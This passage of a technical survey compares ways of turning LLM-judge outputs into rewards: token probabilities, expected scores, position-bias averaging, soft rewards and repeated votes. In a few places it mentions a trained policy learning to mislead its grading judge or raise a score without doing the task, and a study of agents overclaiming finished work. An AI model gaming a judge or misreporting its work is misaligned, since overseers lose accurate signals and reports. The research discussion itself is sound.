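| P(4) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P(5) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 4.35 | 3.65 |

Greedy decoding, which always emits the most likely token, gives both answers a 4. A's expected score is 0.7 higher than B's, because the judge put most of its remaining probability on 5 for A and on 3 for B.

The expected score still discards some of the information in the judge's distribution. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, a study of how to combine several judges, point out that a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 has the same expected score as one that is certain of 2. A yes-or-no verdict avoids this loss because P(yes) determines P(no). *JudgeMoE* also restates the standard result that, if the judge's distribution is calibrated, the expected score has the smallest possible mean squared error, while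 the most likely score has the best chance of matching the human score exactly.

### The tokens and the prompt

"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so a developer who reads only one of them may miss most of the probability. Some models also split a rating of "10" into "1" and "0", so the probability of the first token covers both 1 and 10.

Even tokens that mean the same thing can differ in how well they work as a reward. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used models that process video to judge whether a robot had completed a task. They gave the model the statement that the video shows the robot completing the task, asked whether it was true, and used the log-probability of "True" as the reward. They chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed attempts than that of any other token, including "Yes".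 They also tried the probability of the whole instruction. This worked less well, they argue, because if the task is to peel an apple, the sight of an apple makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot peels it.

The text around the question also affects how well the score tracks progress. In a video of a successful attempt, the score should rise over time, so Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between score and time, where 1 means the score rises throughout. Wrapping the same question in a chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, cut the average correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for another, Molmo2-8B. Finetuning such as RLHF can also shift token probabilities, so a developer needs to check the tokens and the prompt on labelled examples for each judge.

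### Averaging over both orders

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that smaller judges are especially prone to favour an answer because of its position. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both answer orders before choosing a winner can improve accuracy. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Choosing a winner in each order gives each answer one win, a tie. Averaging first gives A a probability of 0.65, so A wins. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with the open model Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The judge could choose either answer or a tie. Choosing the most likely verdict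 in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, and averaging the distributions first gave 73.1%.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders doesn't fully remove the bias, though. Suppose an unbiased judge would give A log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, and that being first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds relative to being second. The judge then gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, which average to 0.61. The average still favors A, but by too little. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.73 exactly, provided the bias is a constant shift. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias altogether.

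### Expected scores against decoded scores

Wang and colleagues note that G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text with GPT-4, had already used the expected score (the mean of the score distribution) without comparing it with the mode (the most likely score). They ran that comparison with four judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which specializes in evaluation.

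The tests used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. Each judge rated the answers separately from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, and named the better one. It did each task with and without writing a brief explanation before the verdict. Picking the correct winner earned 1 point and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 comparisons, counting the four RewardBench categories separately.

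When judges rated each answer separately and gave no explanation, the mean was more accurate for all four judges on both benchmarks. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
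| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Ties explain almost all of the mean's gain over the mode. On RewardBench, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. In those pairs, the mean scored the better answer higher 72% and 69% of the time, while a tie counts as 50%. Multiplying the tie rate by the improvement over 50% attributes 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1-point gain to ties. When the mode didn't tie, it was about as accurate as the mean.

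Asking for finer ratings didn't solve the problem. On a scale from 1 to 99, the mode's tie rate rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell only to 24% for Llama, and its accuracy dropped slightly for both.

Wang and colleagues also turned each pair of score distributions into a predicted preference between 0 and 1 and measured its mean squared error, which is the Brier score when the human label is 0 or 1. On RewardBench, using the mean instead of the mode lowered the error from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama. On MT-Bench, where the label was the average of the human judgments, the error fell from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. These results are for comparisons between two answers, so they don't establish that the expected score of a single answer is calibrated.

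Penalizing uncertainty improved accuracy slightly further. Lowering each answer's scores by a measure of how far the distribution spreads below its mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

The advantage of expected scores also appears in newer models. Liu and colleagues tested six open judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translation and general helpfulness. They measured the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human scores on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. The expected score had a higher correlation than the most likely score in most of the runs where the correlation was defined. It was undefined when, for example, a judge gave every answer the same score. Excluding those runs probably favours the most likely score, which is more prone to this failure.

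No scale was best for every dataset and judge. Each of the five gave the highest correlation for at least one of the 30 combinations. For example, moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale raised the correlation for the judge Gemma-2-9B from 0.141 to 0.180 on translations but lowered it from 0.409 to 0.385 on a helpfulness dataset.

They then trained a small model to combine the scores of all six judges. Its average correlation was 0.263 when given the most likely scores, 0.310 when given the expected scores, and 0.367 when given both. The most likely score therefore carried some information that the expected score lacked, at least for a model that could learn to use it.

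Expected scores produced a larger gain in overall RewardBench accuracy with a judge finetuned for rating. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) finetuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on 4,000 human ratings from 0 to 10. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench was 66.9% with whole-number scores and 84.6% with expected scores. *ALMA* used the judge to pick the best of 200 responses to each prompt, then finetuned the policy on the winners. With only 11 possible whole-number ratings, at least 19 of the 200 responses must share a score, so best-of-N would often have to choose at random among the top-rated ones. Ten rounds of this training brought an 8-billion-parameter base model close to Meta's own finetuned version. No run trained a policy on the whole-number scores, so we don't know how much the readout contributed to that result.

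### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

Token probabilities add less information when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the judge's distribution. When GPT-4o rated answers separately, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, an explanation reduced the average from 0.065 to 0.002, so the probability it gave to either answer was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

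This happens because the score depends on the explanation the judge has just written. In the experiment, the judge generated one explanation per case by greedy decoding, so the distribution covered only the uncertainty left after that explanation.

In the two tasks where the judge gave ratings, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges rated answers separately, leaving out the explanation raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points for the mean but only 1.4 points for the mode. Much of the loss from explanations seems to come from the narrower distribution, because worse judgments alone should have affected the two readouts more equally.

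### Expected scores as a training reward

Wang and colleagues graded fixed answers and did not train any policies. Lee and colleagues trained policies in one of the early experiments with rewards from AI feedback, though Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences.

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to produce rewards in two ways. In the standard method, a judge compares pairs of answers, and the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" become soft labels for training a separate reward model. In the direct method, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the expected score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

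For summaries of Reddit posts, both methods used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge and trained a policy of the same size. Human raters preferred the directly trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard method. They preferred the direct method's summaries to the standard method's 60% of the time. In a dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

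This shows that an expected score can work as a reward even when the judge is weak. The small judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs. But the experiment doesn't show how much the expected score contributed, because the direct method also replaced comparisons with ratings and removed the separate reward model, which Lee and colleagues suspect becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. Isolating the expected score's effect would require comparing it with the most likely rating as the reward.

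### Soft against binary rewards

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to that test in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 30,000 school maths questions or 30,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the last step of the policy's solution, and had to reply "yes" or "no" without reasoning. The reward was either binary (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") or soft, based on the verdict token's probability.

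One judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that Su and colleagues finetuned on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. The table gives the trained policies' test accuracy in percent. Before training, the policy scored 15.0% on the exam questions and 43.4% on maths.

| Algorithm | Judge | Exams, binary | Exams, soft | Maths, binary | Maths, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
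| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6 | 30.3 | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3 | 31.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4 | 30.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1 | 30.0 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3 | 28.8 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1 | 29.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

On the exam questions, soft rewards added 1.9 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and RLOO. They did not improve REINFORCE++, and lowered its score by 1.5 points when the larger judge was used. On maths, soft rewards scored slightly lower in five of six comparisons, and no gap exceeded 0.8 points. Su and colleagues suggest that matching a maths answer to a reference is easy, so the judge's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1 and the two rewards were nearly the same. Answers to exam questions vary more, which leaves more borderline cases where a probability can help.

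The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the readout. With the 72B judge and REINFORCE, switching from binary to soft rewards raised exam accuracy by 3.7 points, and so did keeping the binary reward and switching to REINFORCE++. The exam had 6,000 questions, so the random choice of questions is unlikely to explain gaps of 3 or 4 points. But each setting has only one result, so we can't tell how much a second training run would differ.

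The soft reward may also have changed the strength of the training signal. Su and colleagues sampled the binary verdict from the judge's distribution. If they sampled at temperature 1, a solution with P(yes) = 0.6 would receive a binary reward of 0.6 on average, which equals its soft reward. The two rewards would then favour the same solutions on average, and the soft reward would only remove sampling noise.

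However, the training code divided rewards by their standard deviation within each batch. If half of the solutions in a batch have P(yes) = 0.6 and half have 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1 for soft rewards but 0.5 for binary ones. Dividing by it makes the average gap between the two kinds of solution 2.0 with soft rewards and 0.4 with binary rewards. The penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, so the soft reward pushes the policy five times as hard relative to that penalty. Some of the gain could come from this stronger push.

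The soft reward also depends on which verdict is sampled, because its formula doesn't normalize over the two verdicts. The reward is P(yes) after a sampled "yes" and 1 − P(no) after a sampled "no". If the judge assigns 0.873 to "yes", 0.027 to "no" and 0.10 to other tokens, a sampled "yes" earns 0.873 and a sampled "no" earns 0.973. The difference is negligible if the judge gives almost no probability to other tokens, which is likely for a judge finetuned to reply with one of two words. Normalizing would remove the difference.

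The test scores could also be inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final answers after serving as the training judge or as the source of the smaller judge's training labels. A policy that had learned to mislead it could still get a high test score. This is less of a worry because the grader agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86). Longer runs on up to 100,000 questions used only binary rewards, so they don't show whether the advantage of soft rewards lasts.

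A reward with more levels can lead to lower accuracy. Su and colleagues also compared two rewards that need no judge: a binary check for whether the reference answer appears in the policy's answer, and a soft score for how many words the two answers share. With RLOO, using the soft score instead of the binary check lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 16.6% on the exam questions and from 58.5% to 44.6% on maths. They suspect that the soft score often penalized correct answers because extra words lowered the overlap.

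### Reading "True" instead of generating a number

Chen and colleagues compared token probabilities with numbers that a model writes out in robotics, where robots need feedback during a task as well as at the end. In an existing method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), a model writes a completion percentage for each frame of a video. Chen and colleagues replaced these percentages with the log-probability of "True". The table shows the correlation between score and time on 33 public robot datasets.

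| Model | Written percentages (GVL) | Log-probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

The open models improved greatly, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored slightly higher than the 0.838 reached by Robometer-4B, a model trained to score robot progress. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse with the token probability, perhaps partly because its interface requires a chat template.

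Besides the readout, the two methods differ in how they present the video. GVL shuffles the frames and asks for a number for each one, whereas *TOPReward* shows the video in order up to a given moment and asks one question. A score that just rose with the length of the video would get a perfect correlation, so Chen and colleagues also paired videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, so the score did depend on the task. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. A typical value of 0.19 for successful attempts is far too low to be taken literally as the chance of success, but it can still be useful for ranking.

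The score used to separate successful attempts from failed ones had two parts. The first was how much the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" grew during the video, and the second was a similar "Yes" minus "No" score for the full video. On 279 attempts, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.728 for GVL on the same model.

They also used the log-probabilities to train a robot arm on six tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Steps where the probability of "True" rose got more weight, up to double for a 32-fold rise, whereas ordinary imitation learning weights every step equally. Over 60 trials, the robot completed 68% of the work with weighting and 48% without, and it did better with weighting on all six tasks. The baseline had no weighting, so the experiment doesn't show that written percentages would have worked less well. The judge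 also scored only fixed human demonstrations, so the policy had no chance to find behavior that raised the score without completing the task.

### A precise number for a quick judgment

When the judge answers without reasoning first, the answer-token probability comes from one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network. The judge can't write out an intermediate result, redo a calculation or test a suspicious step. For a long proof, P(yes) = 0.93 may therefore reflect only a first impression, which has none of the sampling noise of eight votes but may still be wrong.

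How much this matters depends on the task. The judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* only had to match the end of a solution to a reference answer, and Su and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would help even there. Checking a proof without a reference is harder. The small judges in Wang and colleagues' experiments relied on explanations to pick the better of two answers. Without explanations, the accuracy of the mean on MT-Bench fell from 80.0% to 76.5% for Llama, from 73.5% to 65.5% for Mistral, and from 75.4% to 33.4% for Prometheus, which is worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, it fell by only 1.4 points on MT-Bench and rose by 1.9 on RewardBench.

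Lee and colleagues found that, with a basic prompt, reasoning slightly raised a larger judge's agreement with human preferences, from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpful dialogue. Averaging the probabilities over several sampled explanations lowered agreement, even though it should have recovered some of the lost uncertainty. These experiments used older models and short explanations, so they are weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

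Skipping the reasoning also saves compute. Yasunaga and colleagues found that their finetuned judge did about equally well with and without it, and that combining reasoning with expected scores would mean sampling several explanations for each response. Their judge already had to score 10 million responses in every round of training (200 for each of 50,000 prompts).

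## What changes when the judge reasons before its verdict?

Written reasoning lets a judge check its work, but it usually settles the verdict before the judge states it, so the verdict token's probability is close to 0 or 1. A developer who wants to know how often the judge would approve an answer has to run the judge several times. More runs won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### The verdict token repeats the reasoning's conclusion

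If the judge has just written "step 4 divides by zero, so the proof fails", its verdict is almost certain to be "no". The probability of "no" could be different if the judge had written a different chain of thought.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how extreme these probabilities can be. The judge was the open model gpt-oss-120b. It read a claim and some evidence, wrote its reasoning, and then chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". Over 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 cases, the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

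Yet the verdicts were much less stable than those probabilities suggest. When Xu ran the same model on a second hosting service, with the same prompts and cases, 22% of the verdicts differed. Small numerical differences between servers may have changed the reasoning, or the services may have configured the model differently. Either way, a token probability of 0.99998 was poor evidence that a rerun would give the same verdict. The narrower score distributions that Wang and colleagues found after explanations have the same cause.

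Leaving out the reasoning would bring back some of the spread, but it can make the judge worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges that gave verdicts without an explanation scored single answers in line with their choices between pairs. Consistency usually fell on the easier test set. On the harder one, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

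### Averaging over possible lines of reasoning

The judge's overall probability of saying "yes" is an average over every chain of thought it might write, weighted by how likely each chain is:

P(yes | x, y) = Σ_c P(c | x, y) · P(yes | x, y, c),

where x is the problem, y is the policy's answer and c is a chain of thought. Statisticians call this marginalizing over c. *Joint Consistency* (2026), which uses a judge to compare solutions, defines the judge's preference in this way, as an expected value over the responses the judge might write.

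There are far too many possible chains to add up, so developers estimate the average by sampling. They run the judge k times and record each vote as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If p is the overall probability of "yes", each vote has mean p. Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so this is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

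SE = √(p(1 − p) / k).

This gives the earlier figure of about 0.15 for p = 0.75 and k = 8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

| Votes | Standard error at p = 0.50 | At p = 0.75 | At p = 0.95 | Chance that answers with p = 0.95 and p = 0.99 both get every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.218 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 61% |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 14% |
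| 128 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.019 | under 0.1% |

The last column matters most once the policy is good and the judge approves nearly everything. With eight votes per answer, the chance that both answers get a perfect score is 0.95⁸ × 0.99⁸, or 61%. The two answers tie 63% of the time, including ties at lower scores. The better answer scores higher only 31% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 5% of the time.

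Sampling noise can also create score differences between equally good answers. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge would approve each of them 95% of the time. With eight votes per answer, all 64 votes are favourable in only 4% of groups. In the rest, at least one answer scores lower by chance, and GRPO magnifies the difference, as it does with other near-ties.

The formula also assumes that the judge samples its reasoning at random. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that repeated verdicts at temperature zero can be nearly identical and give little or no information about the variance. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judge models five times each at temperature zero, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. But in a pilot for *A Judge Should Know What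 Changed* (2026), one judge using a finer grading scale gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature zero. This variation probably comes from hardware and software, so it doesn't show how the judge's reasoning would vary at a normal temperature.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

If the developer can see token probabilities, each chain supplies a probability as well as a vote. Let q be the probability of "yes" at the end of a chain. For a given chain, a sampled vote has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The law of total variance then splits the variance of a single vote into two parts:

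p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

Var(q) comes from differences between chains, and E[q(1 − q)] comes from drawing the final token at random. Averaging q instead of counting votes removes the second term. Both methods estimate the same p, and because q(1 − q) is never negative, averaging is never noisier.

The judge in the opening example gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 after three-quarters of its chains and 0.09 after the rest. The variance of a vote is 0.188, and the variance of the probability, q, is 0.145. Over eight chains, averaging probabilities instead of votes lowers the standard error from 0.153 to 0.135, about the same as counting ten votes. But if every chain ends at 0.99998 or 0.00002, as in Xu's experiment, using probabilities lowers the variance by only 0.00002, because they are already practically votes.

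This comparison holds when the judge samples its verdict at the same temperature that the developer uses to compute q. If every chain ended at 0.60, a judge that always outputs the most likely verdict would vote "yes" every time, so the vote frequency would be 1.0 rather than about 0.60.

Counting sampled verdicts therefore loses less information when the token probabilities after reasoning are close to 0 or 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a sampled yes-or-no verdict a one-bit degradation of the token probability, and leaves it out of the main results because it produces many ties, which discard most of the ranking information. That is a good reason to prefer probabilities when they vary, but a weak one when they are all near 0 or 1.

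### Constitutional AI's soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran into overconfident verdicts in *Constitutional AI* (2022), while trying to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They first finetuned a model on its own revisions of harmful answers. That model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and an evaluator chose the less harmful one according to a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

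Bai and colleagues normalized the evaluator's probabilities for the options "(A)" and "(B)" and used them as soft labels to train a preference model, a reward model that learns from pairs. The training data contained 182,831 comparisons labeled this way and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The preference model, rather than the evaluator, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

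When the evaluator answered without reasoning, using its probabilities as soft labels gave much better results than using hard labels of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and a check on separate test questions supported their suspicion.

Bai and colleagues also tried letting the evaluator think step by step. It usually stated in its reasoning which answer was better, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. Policies trained with these probabilities as labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20% and 80%, so that a label of 99% became 80%, improved the results slightly. Clamping to between 40% and 60% improved the results further, and they used that range for their main results.

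Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference model should learn a score gap equal to the log-odds of the label. The gap is 4.60 for a label of 0.99, 1.39 for 0.80 and 0.41 for 0.60. Clamping labels to 40–60% therefore shrinks the gap for a 0.99 label more than tenfold, which limits how much an overconfident label can distort the reward. But clamping can't recover the uncertainty that the label has lost. If nearly all the original labels are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones are 0.40 or 0.60, and an obvious case gets the same label as a close call.

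Clamping may also have helped because smaller reward gaps push the policy less strongly away from its starting point, and clamping only the AI labels could give harmlessness less weight relative to helpfulness. Bai and colleagues didn't separate these effects, and they judged the improvement qualitatively. They also didn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the evaluator was a pretrained model when it answered directly and a model finetuned to be helpful when it reasoned.

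Getting soft labels from a reasoning evaluator would have required several chains per comparison. On 438 test comparisons, averaging the probabilities from five chains gave a small further gain in accuracy over using one. Using five chains for each training comparison would have meant generating more than 900,000 chains.

A preference model can do some of this averaging. If similar pairs receive conflicting labels of 0 and 1, the standard training loss is lowest when the model predicts how often each label occurs. This cancels some of the randomness in single reasoning chains, provided the data contain enough similar pairs.

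### Reward models that sample their reasoning

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, made the average over chains part of the score. They finetuned Google's small Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to check a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No". Their verifier, GenRM, can also answer without reasoning. With reasoning, it writes K chains, 32 by default, and its score is the average probability of "Yes":

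r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ_i P(Yes | x, y, c_i).

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Two of their example scores, 0.2498 and 0.438, are almost exactly 8/32 and 14/32, which suggests that nearly every chain ended close to 0 or 1 and that counting verdicts would have produced almost the same scores.

In best-of-N tests on grade-school maths problems, using the verifiers to choose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. At all three model sizes, averaging the scores from as few as two sampled reasoning chains beat using a single greedily decoded chain.

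Sampling multiple chains of reasoning accounts for only part of GenRM's success. On college maths questions, a single chain could beat a conventional reward-model head, which reached 53.0%, and 32 chains reached 56.1%. Without reasoning, GenRM performed about as well as the head or slightly better. The reasoning version was also trained on written checks, but the head wasn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Voting couldn't replace training either, as Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to reason and given 32 votes, was a worse judge than the much smaller finetuned models.

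The Chinese company DeepSeek combined sampling with numerical ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B to write its own criteria for a prompt, critique the answers, and give each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. The reward is the sum of an answer's ratings over k samples:

S = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k.

The reward can take 10 different values with one sample, 73 with eight and 289 with 32, so ties become less likely with more samples. The answers appear in a new random order for each sample, which should also average out some position bias. The table shows the model's overall score on four collections of reward-model tests.

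| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One critique, greedy decoding | 69.9 |
| One sampled critique | 67.9 |
| Sum of 8 samples | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 samples | 71.0 |
| Best half of 8 samples | 72.0 |
| Best half of 32 samples | 72.8 |

Using 32 sampled critiques instead of one added 3.1 points, but most of that gain offset the loss from random sampling. Compared with one greedily decoded critique, 32 samples added only 1.1 points.

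The last two rows use a second reward model, trained to recognize critiques that lead to correct ratings. Summing only the half it rated highest worked better than summing them all. Using only the top-rated critique out of 32 scored 71.5, compared with 71.0 for the full sum. Selecting good critiques can therefore help more than adding average ones. But the result no longer estimates the judge's own overall probability or rating, and any bias in the second model enters the reward.

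Liu and colleagues also compared counted votes with token probabilities. A more conventional judge built on the same base model scored 67.0 with one sample, 67.6 with eight counted votes and 68.1 with those votes weighted by token probabilities. The half-point gain from weighting fits the theory, but a single comparison with such a small difference is weak evidence. Another model wrote a critique and then produced its score through a separate scoring head. Using eight samples improved its result by only 0.3 points, because the score hardly varied even when the critique changed a lot.

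Both studies graded fixed answers and did not use the scores to train a policy, so they don't show how much taking more samples would improve reinforcement learning.

### How many votes are worth their cost

Repeated votes may add little when a modern judge has a well-defined task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether AI agents had been honest about leaving work unfinished. The judge ran eight times on each of 774 cases, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. A single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time, so the seven extra runs would help very little if the developer only needs the most common verdict. They would also produce few intermediate rewards, because most vote frequencies would be 0 or 1.

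Close comparisons are less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the most common one. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on roughly a third of the pairs, but on eight pairs it went against its most common verdict more than 20% of the time. Matching the 50-vote majority with 95% probability took 11 votes on average, and 15 for the least stable pairs. The order of the answers varied between runs, so some of the reversals may reflect position bias.

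These figures are for finding the majority verdict. A reward based on the vote frequency itself needs many more votes than a binary reward based on the majority. If p is 0.75, the majority of 11 votes is "yes" about 97% of the time, but the standard error of the vote frequency is still 0.13.

Developers can also run the judge more often on answers whose scores vary more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives the next run to whichever answer has the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of runs so far. As the total number of runs grows, each answer's share becomes proportional to its variance. An answer with p = 0.50 would get about 25 times as many runs as one with p = 0.99, because the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for the first and 0.0099 for the second.

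The variances are unknown at first, so the practical version starts by sampling every answer equally, then uses cautious estimates of the variances. The method is designed to minimize the largest error in any answer's average rating. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 answers, drawing from 30 stored ratings of each. With 50,000 ratings, it came close to the accuracy of equal allocation with 100,000. When GPT-4.1-nano rated helpfulness, for example, the largest error was 0.265 with the adaptive method, 0.413 with equal allocation of the same budget, and 0.291 with equal allocation of twice the budget.

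That saving doesn't carry over directly to a reward based on eight votes, because the equal-sampling stage alone used about 20 ratings per answer. A training run with fewer ratings per answer would need a cruder rule, such as taking three votes and adding more only if they differ.

### A judge can be stable and wrong

More votes bring the vote frequency closer to p, the judge's own rate of approval, but p may be far from the truth. If a judge approves a false proof in 98% of its runs, 1,000 votes will give that proof a vote frequency near 98%.

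*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows this limit in comparisons between AI systems. It measures how many judge verdicts it takes to recover the human preference in 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, fewer than human voters sometimes needed. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference for eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed for 16. For these pairs, the judge either split its verdicts too evenly or favoured the other system, in which case extra verdicts only make the wrong result look more certain.

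Language models can also be consistent but inaccurate on tasks other than judging. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to select genes from experimental data. The models gave nearly identical selections on every run, but some of those selections had no genes in common with those identified by a standard statistical analysis.

Voting could make a judge look better without improving it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* predicts that repeated votes will make verdicts more stable but no more sensitive to real changes in an answer. The experiment to test this prediction has not been run.

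Using several different judges helps if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel combined five open models with two prompts each. It had a correlation of 0.21, so its ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges.

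Votes from one judge should share even more of their errors. If, for illustration, the correlation between runs were 0.8, eight votes would be worth only about 1.2 independent judgments of whether an answer is correct. The standard-error formula still holds because the runs are independent samples of this judge's verdict on a given answer, but any bias in the judge affects all of them.

More independent errors don't guarantee a better verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs in one benchmark, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety benchmark, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

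Asking a judge directly whether the evidence conflicts can reveal errors that repeated votes miss. Xu returned to cases where judges had picked a side despite conflicting evidence, showed them the same evidence without their earlier verdicts, and asked whether it pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of its 44 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and their original verdicts were correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively.

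## Can the evaluator simply be asked how confident it is?

A judge can also write down how confident it is. This takes one run, works with models that return only text, and lets the judge reason first without forcing the result to 0 or 1. Without special training, though, most models keep writing the same few high numbers. Training on answers known to be right or wrong improves the numbers a lot, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from models rating their own answers.

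### Ways of asking

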